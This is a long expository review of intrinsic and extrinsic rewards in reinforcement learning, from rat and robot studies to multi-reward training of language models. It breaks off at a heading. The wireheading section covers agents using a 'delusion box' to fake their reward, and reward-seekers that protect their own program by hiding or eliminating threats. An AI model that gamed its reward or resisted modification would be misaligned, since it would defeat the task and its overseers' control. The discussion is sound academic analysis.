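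Berto and colleagues call the first reward drive reduction, but their formula punishes distance from the target instead of rewarding a fall in it. The robot loses 1 point per step for each unit below the target and half a point for each unit above it, and it earns 1 point at the target. The researchers varied how fast the robot used energy and whether all the stations recharged it equally. With pleasure added, the robots behaved as follows:

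| Energy use | Stations recharge equally | Stations recharge differently |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (0.1 per step) | Stayed mostly in the most pleasant station | Used a pleasant station with a weak charge and the most pleasant one |
| Regular (1 per step) | Preferred the more pleasant stations | Balanced pleasure against a strong charge |
| Fast (3 per step) | Used the nearest station | Stayed at the station with the strongest charge |

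Pleasure had little effect on the robots that used energy fastest, because they had to recharge almost constantly to survive. It had the most effect on those that used energy slowest. When the stations differed, these slower-consuming robots did better with pleasure than without, partly because one of the more pleasant stations also suited their modest needs.

When the stations were equal, the slow robot's reward got worse during training. Berto and colleagues conclude that it preferred pleasure to balance. But a robot that sits in the most pleasant station with a full battery scores −10 + 4 = −6 per step, while one at its energy target away from any station scores +1, so a robot trained on this reward should have learned to leave. The learning algorithm received the distance from the energy target but not the direction, so a robot with 10 units of energy could not tell from that input whether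 it had too little or too much. The result may therefore reflect weak learning more than a strong preference for pleasure.

The fixed pleasure also differs from liking in rats, which changes with the body's needs. Berto and colleagues call the fixed pleasure a first step and plan to let it vary. The agent learned from the sum of the two rewards, so the study shows how pleasure can distort the satisfaction of a need but doesn't test whether separate value estimates would help.

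### Whether one number can express every goal

Researchers also disagree about whether a single reward is enough in principle. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising one reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises its food, for example, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that animals and people pursue several objectives, which one number can't always represent. They also argued that training a powerful agent on a single number creates unacceptable risks, and favoured giving it a separate reward for each objective.

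A weighted sum can miss a policy that meets every need. Suppose three policies bring an animal food and water in the amounts (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If food has a weight of w and water a weight of 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced policy, although it is the only one that supplies both food and water. A rule that maximises the lower of the two amounts does select it, because its lower amount is 4 and the lower amount for each of the others is 0. If the balanced policy brought (6, 6), the weighted sum would also select it for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

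However, a single reward can take forms other than a weighted sum. A designer could reward the agent each time the lower of its two running totals, meals and drinks, rises. An agent that eats four meals and then takes four drinks would earn 1 for each drink and nothing for the meals, for a total of 4. An agent that eats ten meals and never drinks would earn nothing. This reward matches the balanced goal exactly, as long as the agent keeps track of how much it has eaten and drunk.

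In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney proved which goals a single reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories, and among gambles on those histories. A single reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** it is possible to rank any two prospects, or to call them equally good.
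- **Transitivity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of some third prospect does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **A condition on time:** putting the same step before two futures may scale the difference between them, but it cannot create a preference or reverse one.

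An agent whose goal is to maximise the lower of its food and drink totals can violate the time condition. At the start, four meals alone and four drinks alone are both worth nothing, because each leaves the other total at zero. After the agent has eaten four meals, four drinks are worth 4 and four more meals are still worth nothing, so eating has created a preference for drinks. The problem disappears if the agent observes both totals, since the reward for each step then depends only on what it observes.

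Other goals violate independence. A designer responsible for many agents might want to maximise the lower of their average food and average water. Sending half of them to the food and half to the water gives averages of (5, 5), which beats (4, 4), although every agent lacks one or the other. A single agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two extreme policies has the same averages, so the designer ranks the coin toss above both of its possible outcomes. No single reward for the agent can reproduce this ranking, because the expected reward of a coin toss is halfway between the rewards of its outcomes and can't exceed both.

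### When one reward only makes learning harder

A single reward can express a goal perfectly and still be difficult to learn from. An agent rewarded for raising the lower of its food and water totals gets nothing for its first meals, so it can't learn that eating helps until it also drinks. With separate rewards, it would learn something from the first meal and the first drink. But if it then added the two values, it would be using the weighted sum again and would never select the balanced policy. It could instead choose the action whose lower value is highest. However, value estimates are averages, so the agent could still treat an even chance of getting only food or only water as a balanced diet.

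Dulberg and colleagues' results and Agent57's better performance with separate networks are good evidence that separation can help an agent learn. They do not support Vamplew's claim that a single number cannot express some goals, because in both cases a single reward could express the goal, and the researchers trained agents on one for comparison. Vamplew's claim depends on the goal itself, and can be checked using Bowling and colleagues' conditions.

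Language models can also have trouble with goals that call for a limited amount of something. In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose tested existing models in simple simulations where they had to keep one or more levels near a target, or balance several objectives with diminishing returns. The models often did well for many steps, then began to ignore the targets or maximise a single objective. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave the models these goals as instructions rather than training them on satiable rewards, so the experiment does not show whether such training would have prevented these failures.

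## Agents that can alter what they perceive

An agent rewarded for keeping its water level up can get that reward by drinking or by tampering with the gauge that measures the level. Such tampering is called wireheading, and it earns the agent as much reward as drinking does until the agent runs out of water. According to *Delusion Box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience, gives simpler worlds more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but theorists use it to reason about how a very capable agent would behave.

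Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked whether agents with other aims would cheat too. They imagined a delusion box between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program d, which the box applies to whatever the world sends:

what the agent observes = d(what the world sends)

At first, d leaves the agent's inputs unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to show a full water tank, a finished task or a blank screen. The box represents any means of tampering with one's own inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers the reward.

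The agents in the argument have unlimited computing power and perfect memory, and have explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists. Nothing in the world can harm them at this stage. Ring and Orseau argue for most of their conclusions rather than prove them.

### Which agents use the box

They compared four agents that differ only in what they value and when:

| Agent | Utility u at a given step | Steps that count | Uses the box? |
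|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | u = r, the reward it observes | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | u = 1 when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Each step counts half as much as the one before | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | u = 1 if it predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | u = −ρ(h) | Only the step m steps ahead | Not consistently |

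The reward-seeker programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will use the box at the latest when

probability that the box exists > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.5 per step needs to be two-thirds sure. The goal-seeker can be much less sure, because it values speed. If reaching the real goal takes ten steps and the box can fake the right observation in one, a probability above 2⁻⁹ (about 0.2%) is enough.

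The prediction-seeker sets the box to show something simple, such as an endless blank screen, and never makes another wrong prediction. Its reward is cognitive by Berlyne's test, because it depends on comparing an expectation with an observation. So the argument does not separate sensory rewards from cognitive ones.

The knowledge-seeker's utility is u = −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all the worlds that fit its history h, so the agent gains by ruling worlds out. If it starts with eight equally likely worlds and shows itself only a blank screen, all eight still fit and u stays at −1. Three yes-or-no observations of the real world, each ruling out half of the remaining worlds, leave one world and raise u to −1/8. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows which world it is in when it plans, and they expect the learning version to end up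 behaving the same way.

In the MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that the agent can't put new knowledge into its own observations, because it already knows what it would put there. This is true of an agent with unlimited computing power, but a real one could have the box run a long calculation and be surprised by every result. An agent rewarded for learning progress might be even easier to satisfy. The box could play it one new tune after another, and its predictor would improve on each tune while the agent learned nothing about the outside world.

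Adding curiosity to a task reward doesn't protect the task reward either. The reward-seeker's observation consists of a reward and other information, and the box can replace the reward while leaving the rest unchanged. Suppose an agent gets 0.6 for its task and 0.3 for what it learns while doing it, a total of 0.9. With the box, it gets 1 without doing the task and can still get at least 0.3 by exploring, a total of at least 1.3. The agent therefore explores and neglects its task. Learning separate value estimates for the two rewards would not change this, because the box corrupts the task reward before the agent learns from it.

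### Other ways to avoid the box

An agent can have a reason to leave its sensors alone even if it doesn't seek knowledge. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes that an agent should assign utility to the state of the world as its model describes it. If such an agent wanted water in a tank, it would see no benefit in a false reading, because its model would predict that the tank would still be empty. The agent needs an accurate model for this, as every capable agent does. The paper gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, a more urgent problem than wireheading.

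A trained agent also might not want the box at all, because it may not seek reward in the way Ring and Orseau assume. Their reward-seeker explicitly plans to receive the highest signal, whereas *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that a learning agent usually comes to want the things that preceded reward. For example, a child learns that eating candy predicts a reward of 1. She later learns that certain signals in her brain predict it too, but the candy already accounts for the whole reward, so the reward prediction error is zero and she doesn't learn to want the signals themselves. Byrnes expects that some credit may still go to the reward signal, which would produce a weak desire for reward alongside other desires.

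This is a good objection for an agent that has never tried the box. But if an agent that earns 0.5 per step tries the box once, it receives 1. That is a prediction error of about +0.5, which makes the agent more likely to return. An exploration bonus makes the first visit more likely, so in an agent with both rewards, curiosity could lead it to the box and the task reward could then keep it there.

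### Seeking knowledge without seeking noise

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proved that an agent of this type explores its world optimally without a teacher or a reward, but the design worked only in worlds without randomness. Any unlikely observation lowers ρ(h), whether or not it teaches the agent anything. In the interview, Orseau grants that the agent might stare forever at a television showing static, and that this could well be called self-delusion.

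A version of the agent receives a reward of −log ξ(e) for an observation e, where ξ(e) is the probability it gave to e beforehand. If the agent believes a closed box is equally likely to hold a red ball or a blue one, opening the box gives it 1 bit of reward, once. Looking at a screen that shows one of 1,024 patterns at random gives it 10 bits every time.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain. Before it acts, the new agent expects to gain

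Σ w(ν) × KL(ν ‖ ξ)

Here w(ν) is the agent's confidence in a hypothesis ν about the world, and KL measures how far ν's forecast differs from ξ, the agent's overall forecast. The red-ball hypothesis gives red a probability of 1 and the overall forecast gives it 0.5, a difference of 1 bit. The same is true for blue, so the expected gain is 1 bit. Every hypothesis makes the same forecast about the screen, so the expected gain from watching it is zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that surprise and information gain coincide in worlds without randomness.

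*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, compared them on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. When a square next to the start produced random patterns, the surprise-seeking agents stayed to watch it, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. In 200 steps on a grid without that square, the information-seeking agent visited an average of 98.8% of the reachable squares, and the surprise-seeking agent rewarded with −log ξ(e) visited 72.7%.

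Those figures come from agents that held a separate belief about every square. The researchers also tried agents that were uncertain only about the location of a reward dispenser. The information-seeker then covered just 77.2% of the grid, because after finding the dispenser it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. What a knowledge-seeking agent investigates depends on the hypotheses its designer gives it.

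### Exploring until something breaks

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But an agent that never deceives itself can still be dangerous to itself and to others, because the formula for information gain doesn't include the damage an experiment does.

The reward-seeker in its box is no safer. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the world read and rewrite the agent's program. Under simplified conditions, the reward-seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact, because the box already supplies its reward. They suggest that a goal-seeker with a rewritable program might protect itself by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The knowledge-seeker also has a reason to protect its program, because it needs to keep choosing what to observe.

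Exploration brings its own danger. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem about strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In any computable world, such an agent's expected reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. An agent in a trap meets this standard easily, because no other behaviour would do better there.

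The theorem also requires that the real world never offers nearly maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or ends up unable to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an autopilot that could not crash would have lost most of its ability to fly.

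Their proof depends on showing that the agent tries everything. For example, a robot in a power station might have pressed an unmarked switch 20 times with no benefit. In one possible world, which is computable and matches everything the robot has seen, the 21st press brings maximal reward forever. A robot that stopped pressing would fall short of the best possible reward in that world, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The robot must therefore keep trying the switch, however rarely. If each press has a 1% chance of wrecking the robot, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500.

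Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that come close to the best possible reward only on average over time. They also mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, but he never tried it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

The theorem covers agents that seek reward, so it does not directly apply to an agent that seeks only knowledge. Orseau and colleagues showed that their knowledge-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, presumably because it could learn little once trapped. But two of the agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss use its method of exploring. One of them, BayesExp, keeps separate value estimates for reward and information gain. It pursues information whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold, which shrinks over time, and pursues reward otherwise.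 BayesExp still ends up destroyed or incapacitated, even though it keeps the two rewards separate until it chooses which to pursue. This separation lets a designer see when the agent is exploring but does not make the exploration safe.

An agent can escape this fate by giving up the guarantee. AIXI does so, as an example from Cohen and colleagues illustrates. Button A always pays 0.5. Button B pays nothing at first, and may or may not start paying 1 at some unknown moment. The agent believes at the outset that B never pays with a probability of 50% and that it pays from the beginning with a probability of 25%. If it discounts by 0.9 per step, trying B once at the start and then returning to A if it fails is worth

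0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

This is more than the 0.5 from A. But if the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 102/103 sure that B will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never presses B again, even if B starts giving rewards at step 101. *Musings on Exploration* defends this behavior, arguing that an agent has reason to explore only if it expects no irreversible trap and expects to gain more from the knowledge than it loses by exploring. On this view, the theorem is an argument against a particular standard of optimality and not against cautious curiosity.

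Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor explore on its behalf. The more information it expects exploration to yield, the more likely it is to hand over control. Few other designs use curiosity to determine when to ask for help while leaving the choice of what to try to someone else. In the long run, Mentee is guaranteed to do at least as well as the mentor and to stop asking for help. In a small simulated world with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the agents that explore for themselves. The guarantee depends on how well the mentor judges danger.

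### Why an animal still sees the spider

A brain that learned everything from one reward could delude itself even without a device that alters its inputs. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes imagines a man named Ned whose whole brain adjusts after any bad experience to make that experience less likely. While camping, Ned hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, which is reasonable, but he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

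Scott Alexander's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about lions. Recognising a lion is unpleasant, so a visual cortex trained on pleasure would learn not to recognise lions. Both writers conclude that brains train perception in some other way. According to Byrnes, early sensory processing learns only from prediction errors, some later areas receive a reward for noticing important things, whether good or bad, and the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward, hardly learn at all.

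Artificial agents seem to contradict this. The agents that played Montezuma's Revenge with only the score as reward had no separate signal for perception, and similar agents learn to spot enemies in many games because they lose points when they miss one. Reward can evidently train perception under some conditions, one of which is that the reward must not depend on what the agent thinks it sees. An agent in the game loses a life whether or not it noticed the skull, but Ned's bad experience began when he recognised the spider.

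An agent can learn from ordinary reward to notice threats only if it survives its mistakes. Suppose that noticing a lion gives an animal a reward of −1, because it feels fear. Not noticing the lion gives 0 nine times out of ten, and the tenth time the lion kills the animal, which counts as −100. Not noticing is therefore worth −10 on average, so an agent that could learn from its deaths would learn to look. A game-playing agent can do this because it dies thousands of times in training. An animal learns only from the encounters it survives, and in those, not noticing felt better. The claim that perception needs its own training signal is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is convincing for animals and for any robot that can't be destroyed many times in training.

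Byrnes's essay is a reply to Silver and colleagues' *Reward is enough*. He argues that their claim is trivial if the reward is evolutionary success and mostly false if it is a signal the brain learns from during life. He admits that they might count a system with several training signals as reinforcement learning, in which case much of the disagreement is about words.

A signal used to train beliefs shouldn't necessarily be used to choose actions as well. Prediction error works well for training a visual system, which has to make sense of whatever the eyes send it. But if the animal also moved its eyes to avoid prediction errors, it would stare at a blank wall, like the prediction-seeker.

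Alexander's harder case is an action whose main result is a belief. Someone glimpses a yellowish blob that might be a lion and has to turn their head to find out. Most people would turn, but many put off opening a budgeting program when they suspect they are behind on their taxes. Alexander suggests that brain areas partly trained by pleasure may handle unfamiliar tasks like taxes. Those areas could not make a person believe the taxes were done, but they could lead the person to avoid checking. He calls this speculation. The balloon players who asked to see how many points they had missed show that people don't always avoid bad news, though little depended on those points, so the players had little dread to outweigh their curiosity.

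Byrnes also argues that two choices may need two rewards even when perception is not involved. A young songbird has to learn how to sing and how much time to spend practising. Rewarding it for singing well teaches the right notes but makes practice least attractive to the birds that need it most. Rewarding improvement doesn't solve this, because a bad singer that improves slowly would find practice dull and give up. Byrnes proposes rewarding the brain area that controls the notes when the song is good, and the area that allocates time when the bird practises despite singing badly. He says evolution arrived at the same solution, citing a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg. If he is right, learning progress is a poor reward for skills that an animal must acquire however slowly it learns.

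### A drug that feels like a proof

Consider a mathematician who has spent years trying to prove a famous conjecture. Someone offers her a drug that produces exactly the feeling of having succeeded. She could compare it with some alternatives:

| Offer | Feeling of success | Learns why the conjecture is true | Finds the proof herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | Yes | No | No |
| The drug with a false memory of a proof | Yes | No | No |
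| A colleague's correct proof | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Years of further work, if successful | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If she worked only for the feeling, she would take the drug, as the reward-seeker takes the box. Curiosity gives her a reason to refuse. She knows the drug will make her feel triumphant whether the conjecture is true or false, so her expected information gain about the conjecture is zero.

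The false memory is a harder test. If she now thinks the conjecture is equally likely to be true or false, the drug would reduce her uncertainty from 1 bit to 0, and a program that measured only her confidence before and after would record a full bit of learning. She can refuse because she judges the offer while she still knows that the certainty would be fake. If someone slipped the drug into her coffee, her curiosity would be satisfied and she would stop working. The 2011 argument for knowledge-seeking agents depends on the assumption that nobody can do this to them. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, later pointed out that a real agent's memory is part of the world, so the world can change it.

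She might also be disappointed by her colleague's proof, even though it would tell her everything she wanted to know about the conjecture. Curiosity doesn't explain that disappointment, but she may want the credit or the experience of solving the problem herself. Refusing the drug doesn't show that she is curious either, because people with no interest in mathematics also turn down pleasant drugs, often from fear of addiction.

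She might also refuse just because her past rewards came from proofs and none came from this drug, in which case a single dose could change her mind. Curiosity about the conjecture would give her no reason to take another dose, though curiosity about the drug is a reason to try it in the first place.

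## Language models trained on several rewards at once

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has no body, so it has no sensory reward like a rat's. The nearest counterpart is an external score for its answer, such as 1 if a program finds the final number correct and 0 if not, and the nearest counterpart to a cognitive reward is a signal that the training program computes from the model's own uncertainty or progress. The comparison is loose because a score for correctness doesn't act on any senses, but the same three questions about sources, value estimates and choices apply. For example, researchers can train a model on maths problems by rewarding correct answers, or by rewarding confident answers whether or not they are right. The reward for confidence resembles the drug that would give the mathematician a feeling of success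 without a proof.

### How adding rewards loses information

Many recent experiments use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, each answer earns a reward, and GRPO calculates how good each one was compared with the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The game-playing agents compared each outcome with a learned value estimate, whereas GRPO uses the group's average. For these models, the question is therefore whether each reward has its own average, rather than its own value estimate.

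Training a language model on several rewards usually doesn't keep them separate, because designers add them up before calculating the advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards information. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 for correctness and 1 for following the required format. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. Subtracting the mean (1) and dividing by the standard deviation (1.41) gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer earns only one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, but the advantages are the same. Training therefore reinforces an answer that earns both rewards no more strongly than an answer that earns one.

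Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), calculates an advantage for each reward separately and then adds the advantages:

| Total rewards of the two answers | Advantages if the rewards are added first | Advantages if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
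| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

GDPO then rescales the results across the whole batch of questions, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. This changes the figures in the last column but not their proportions.

GDPO still loses some information. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. It does for each reward separately (0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for one, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the other), but these cancel when GDPO adds them. The same happens whenever two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards give every answer in the group the same total.

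GDPO therefore keeps the rewards separate for one step longer than GRPO does. The rewards come from separate sources and GDPO averages each one separately, but it combines them into one number per answer before the model learns from them. As with the RND agent, a designer who later wanted a different balance between the rewards would have to retrain the model.

### What separate normalisation changed

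Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with a single-reward baseline, GRPO trained on the summed rewards. In one experiment, small models learned to call external tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Over five training runs, the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, which was to stop dividing by the standard deviation. This distinguishes totals of 0 and 2 from totals of 0 and 1, but the model trained that way never learned the format.

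In the maths experiment, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. These were the results on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students:

| Model | Correct: before training | Correct: GRPO | Correct: GDPO | Too long: before training | Too long: GRPO | Too long: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
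| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods taught the models to be brief but made them somewhat less accurate, and GDPO reduced accuracy less than GRPO did. Across three models and five sets of maths problems, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the 15 comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15. The accuracy results don't fully support Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO is better in every setting.

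The method of normalising may explain why its advantage was most consistent on length. By this stage of training, overlong answers were rare, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies a rare failure. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, half of them correct, and the only one that is too long is correct:

| Answer | Number in the group | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
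| Correct and short | 7 | +1.10 | +1.22 |
| Wrong and short | 8 | −0.85 | −0.72 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 |

GRPO discourages the long correct answer as much as a short wrong one. GDPO discourages it almost four times as much, although the designer gave both rewards the same weight. The stronger penalty is useful if the length limit is strict, but a designer who cares mainly about correct answers might not want it.

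Changing the reward weights did not work reliably. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers barely changed, and they saw a clear effect only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. The best accuracy came from combining this rule with GDPO, which keeps the rewards' averages separate. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 57.7% on AIME, higher than before training, and 12.3% of its answers were too long. With GRPO and the same rule, it reached 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers were too long.

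A coding experiment added a third reward, for programs that ran without errors. With two rewards, GDPO's test pass rate was 1 to 3 percentage points higher than GRPO's. With three, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and fewer of its answers were too long.

Other researchers soon adopted the method. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train an agent that searches for information, and *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that improves prompts for image generators. This adoption shows that people found the argument persuasive, but it does not test whether the argument is correct. The original experiments also provide only indirect evidence about cognitive reward, because correctness, format, length and bugs are all external scores.

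### Bonuses for unfamiliar answers

A model trained only on correctness tends to settle early on a few ways of solving problems. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried to prevent this with curiosity. They began by counting how often the model had produced similar answers, as earlier researchers had counted an agent's visits to each state. But their method of grouping answers put most of them into the same few groups, so the counts revealed little. They turned instead to how improbable the model had found its own words:

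B = −(average log probability of the tokens in the answer)

reward = r + ω × min(|r| / κ, αB)

Here r is the score for correctness, ω is the weight on curiosity, α scales the bonus, and κ limits the bonus to a fraction of the score. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, κ is 2, and ω and α are both 1. A familiar answer with B = 0.1 gets a total of 1.1 if correct and −0.9 if wrong. An unfamiliar one with B = 0.8 reaches the limit of 0.5, so it gets 1.5 if correct and −0.5 if wrong. The model is therefore rewarded most for an unusual correct answer and least for a confident mistake, and a wrong answer never gets a higher total than a correct one, however unusual it is.

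Dai and colleagues compared GRPO with and without this bonus on a model with 4 billion parameters. The bonus raised the average score on four sets of maths problems from 48.2 to 50.6. The gain was 2.5 percentage points on each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers, or less than one extra problem out of 30. The bonus helped only if its weight fell during training. With a constant weight, the average was the same as with no bonus. Reducing the weight gradually produced 48.7 or 49.7, depending on the shape of the decline, and the best result came from keeping the bonus strong at first and then removing it abruptly.

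They attribute this to the value of strong exploration early on. GRPO's reward normalisation may be another reason, because it can cancel a gradual reduction in the curiosity weight. If two correct answers have curiosity bonuses of 0.1 and 0.2, their totals are 1.1 and 1.2. GRPO then gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, which discourages the more familiar answer as strongly as it would a wrong answer beside a right one. Halving the weight makes the totals 1.05 and 1.10, but the advantages stay the same. In groups like this, curiosity keeps its full effect until its weight is almost zero. GDPO would avoid the problem because it applies the weights after normalising. With a curiosity weight of 0.1, the advantages would be only −0.07 and +0.07 before the batch is rescaled.

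Dai and colleagues also tested a different bonus with PPO, a learning algorithm that does use a value estimate. They trained up to 16 estimates of the same future score on different samples of the data and used their disagreement as a sign of how unfamiliar an answer was. They added this bonus directly to the advantage. The average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6 with 16 estimates but only to 46.6 with two. All of these estimates predict the reward for correctness, and none predicts future curiosity bonuses.

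*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapts Random Network Distillation to text. Its method, first called i-MENTOR and later IMAGINE, computes one novelty bonus for each complete answer and gives it only to wrong answers. To stop the bonus from lowering the advantage of a correct answer, the method calculates the advantage from the score alone and adds the bonus afterwards.

This protects correct answers but can encourage wrong ones. If one answer in a group of five is correct, each of the others has an advantage of −0.45. The bonus can be as large as 0.5 at the start of training, so it could raise the advantage of the most unusual wrong answer to +0.05 and make that answer slightly more likely. If all five answers are wrong, every advantage is zero before the bonus is added, and the bonus alone determines what the model learns. A designer may want this on a problem that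 the model cannot yet solve, and the bonus shrinks as training goes on.

Gao and colleagues compared the same algorithms with and without i-MENTOR's bonus. In their hardest number puzzles, the model had to combine four numbers to reach a target, and its accuracy rose from 38.7% with GRPO to 47.4% with i-MENTOR. On easier school maths, it rose from 80.8% to 82.5%. They also report a 22% relative improvement on AIME, from 30% to 36.7%, but this is only two more problems out of 30.

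Their experiments provide only weak evidence for adding the bonus after the advantage is calculated. On a mixture of three-number and four-number puzzles, accuracy was 67.1% without a bonus, 69.4% with a bonus for every answer and 70.7% with a bonus for wrong answers only. Moving the bonus to after the advantage calculation raised accuracy to 71.3%, but that gain is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 2 points.

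It is also unclear whether the bonus measures novelty in any useful sense. Gao and colleagues show that answers stay more diverse with i-MENTOR, but they measure diversity by the predictor's error, the same quantity they reward. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such errors capture meaningful novelty in a line of reasoning. It also warns that simply adding an intrinsic reward to the task reward can distort what a model learns, and suggests borrowing from earlier reinforcement learning the idea of separate policies for exploration and the task.

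### Learning progress as a guide to practice

A curiosity signal can determine what a model practises without affecting how its attempts are scored. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) used learning progress in this way. Its agent, a small language model with 248 million parameters, played a text game in which it could pick up objects, grow plants and feed animals. It chose from 25,000 goals, such as growing a lion, each paired with a set of available objects. About 80% of the goals were impossible. For instance, the agent couldn't grow a lion without water, because it first needed water to grow plants.

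A second copy of the language model learned to predict from the wording of a goal how likely the agent was to succeed. The researchers kept older versions of this predictor and measured absolute progress as

progress = |predicted success now − predicted success earlier|

The agent mostly picked goals in proportion to this progress, but always chose some at random. The predictor learned which goals were alike, so practice at growing one plant changed its estimates for others. For goals the agent had never practised, the predictor's estimates of success were off by 11 percentage points on average.

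Choosing goals well mattered because the hardest ones, which involved growing a carnivore, made up only about 25 of the 25,000 goals. An agent that chose goals at random would attempt these about 500 times in 500,000 rounds, possibly before it had learned the easier steps they require. With MAGELLAN, the agent reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category of possible goal. Random choice did not achieve this, and neither did a simpler measure of progress that treated every goal separately. An agent whose designers had sorted the goals into groups in advance learned faster than the agent with MAGELLAN.

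MAGELLAN's two signals, learning progress and success, come from different sources and control different decisions. Learning progress selects the goal, and success at the goal trains the agent's actions. A separate network predicts success. Byrnes proposed the same division for the songbird. The agent that chose goals at random serves as the baseline trained on task reward alone. The results show that learning progress can organise practice. Gaven and colleagues did not test whether keeping it out of the reward is better, because no agent received the sum of success and progress as its reward.

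The main weakness of absolute progress is that it attracts agents to random variation. The game also avoided this problem, because its impossible goals always fail. Goals that succeed half the time by pure luck would be a harder test. Gaven and colleagues caution against generalising from a small model in a controlled game.

### Training on confidence alone

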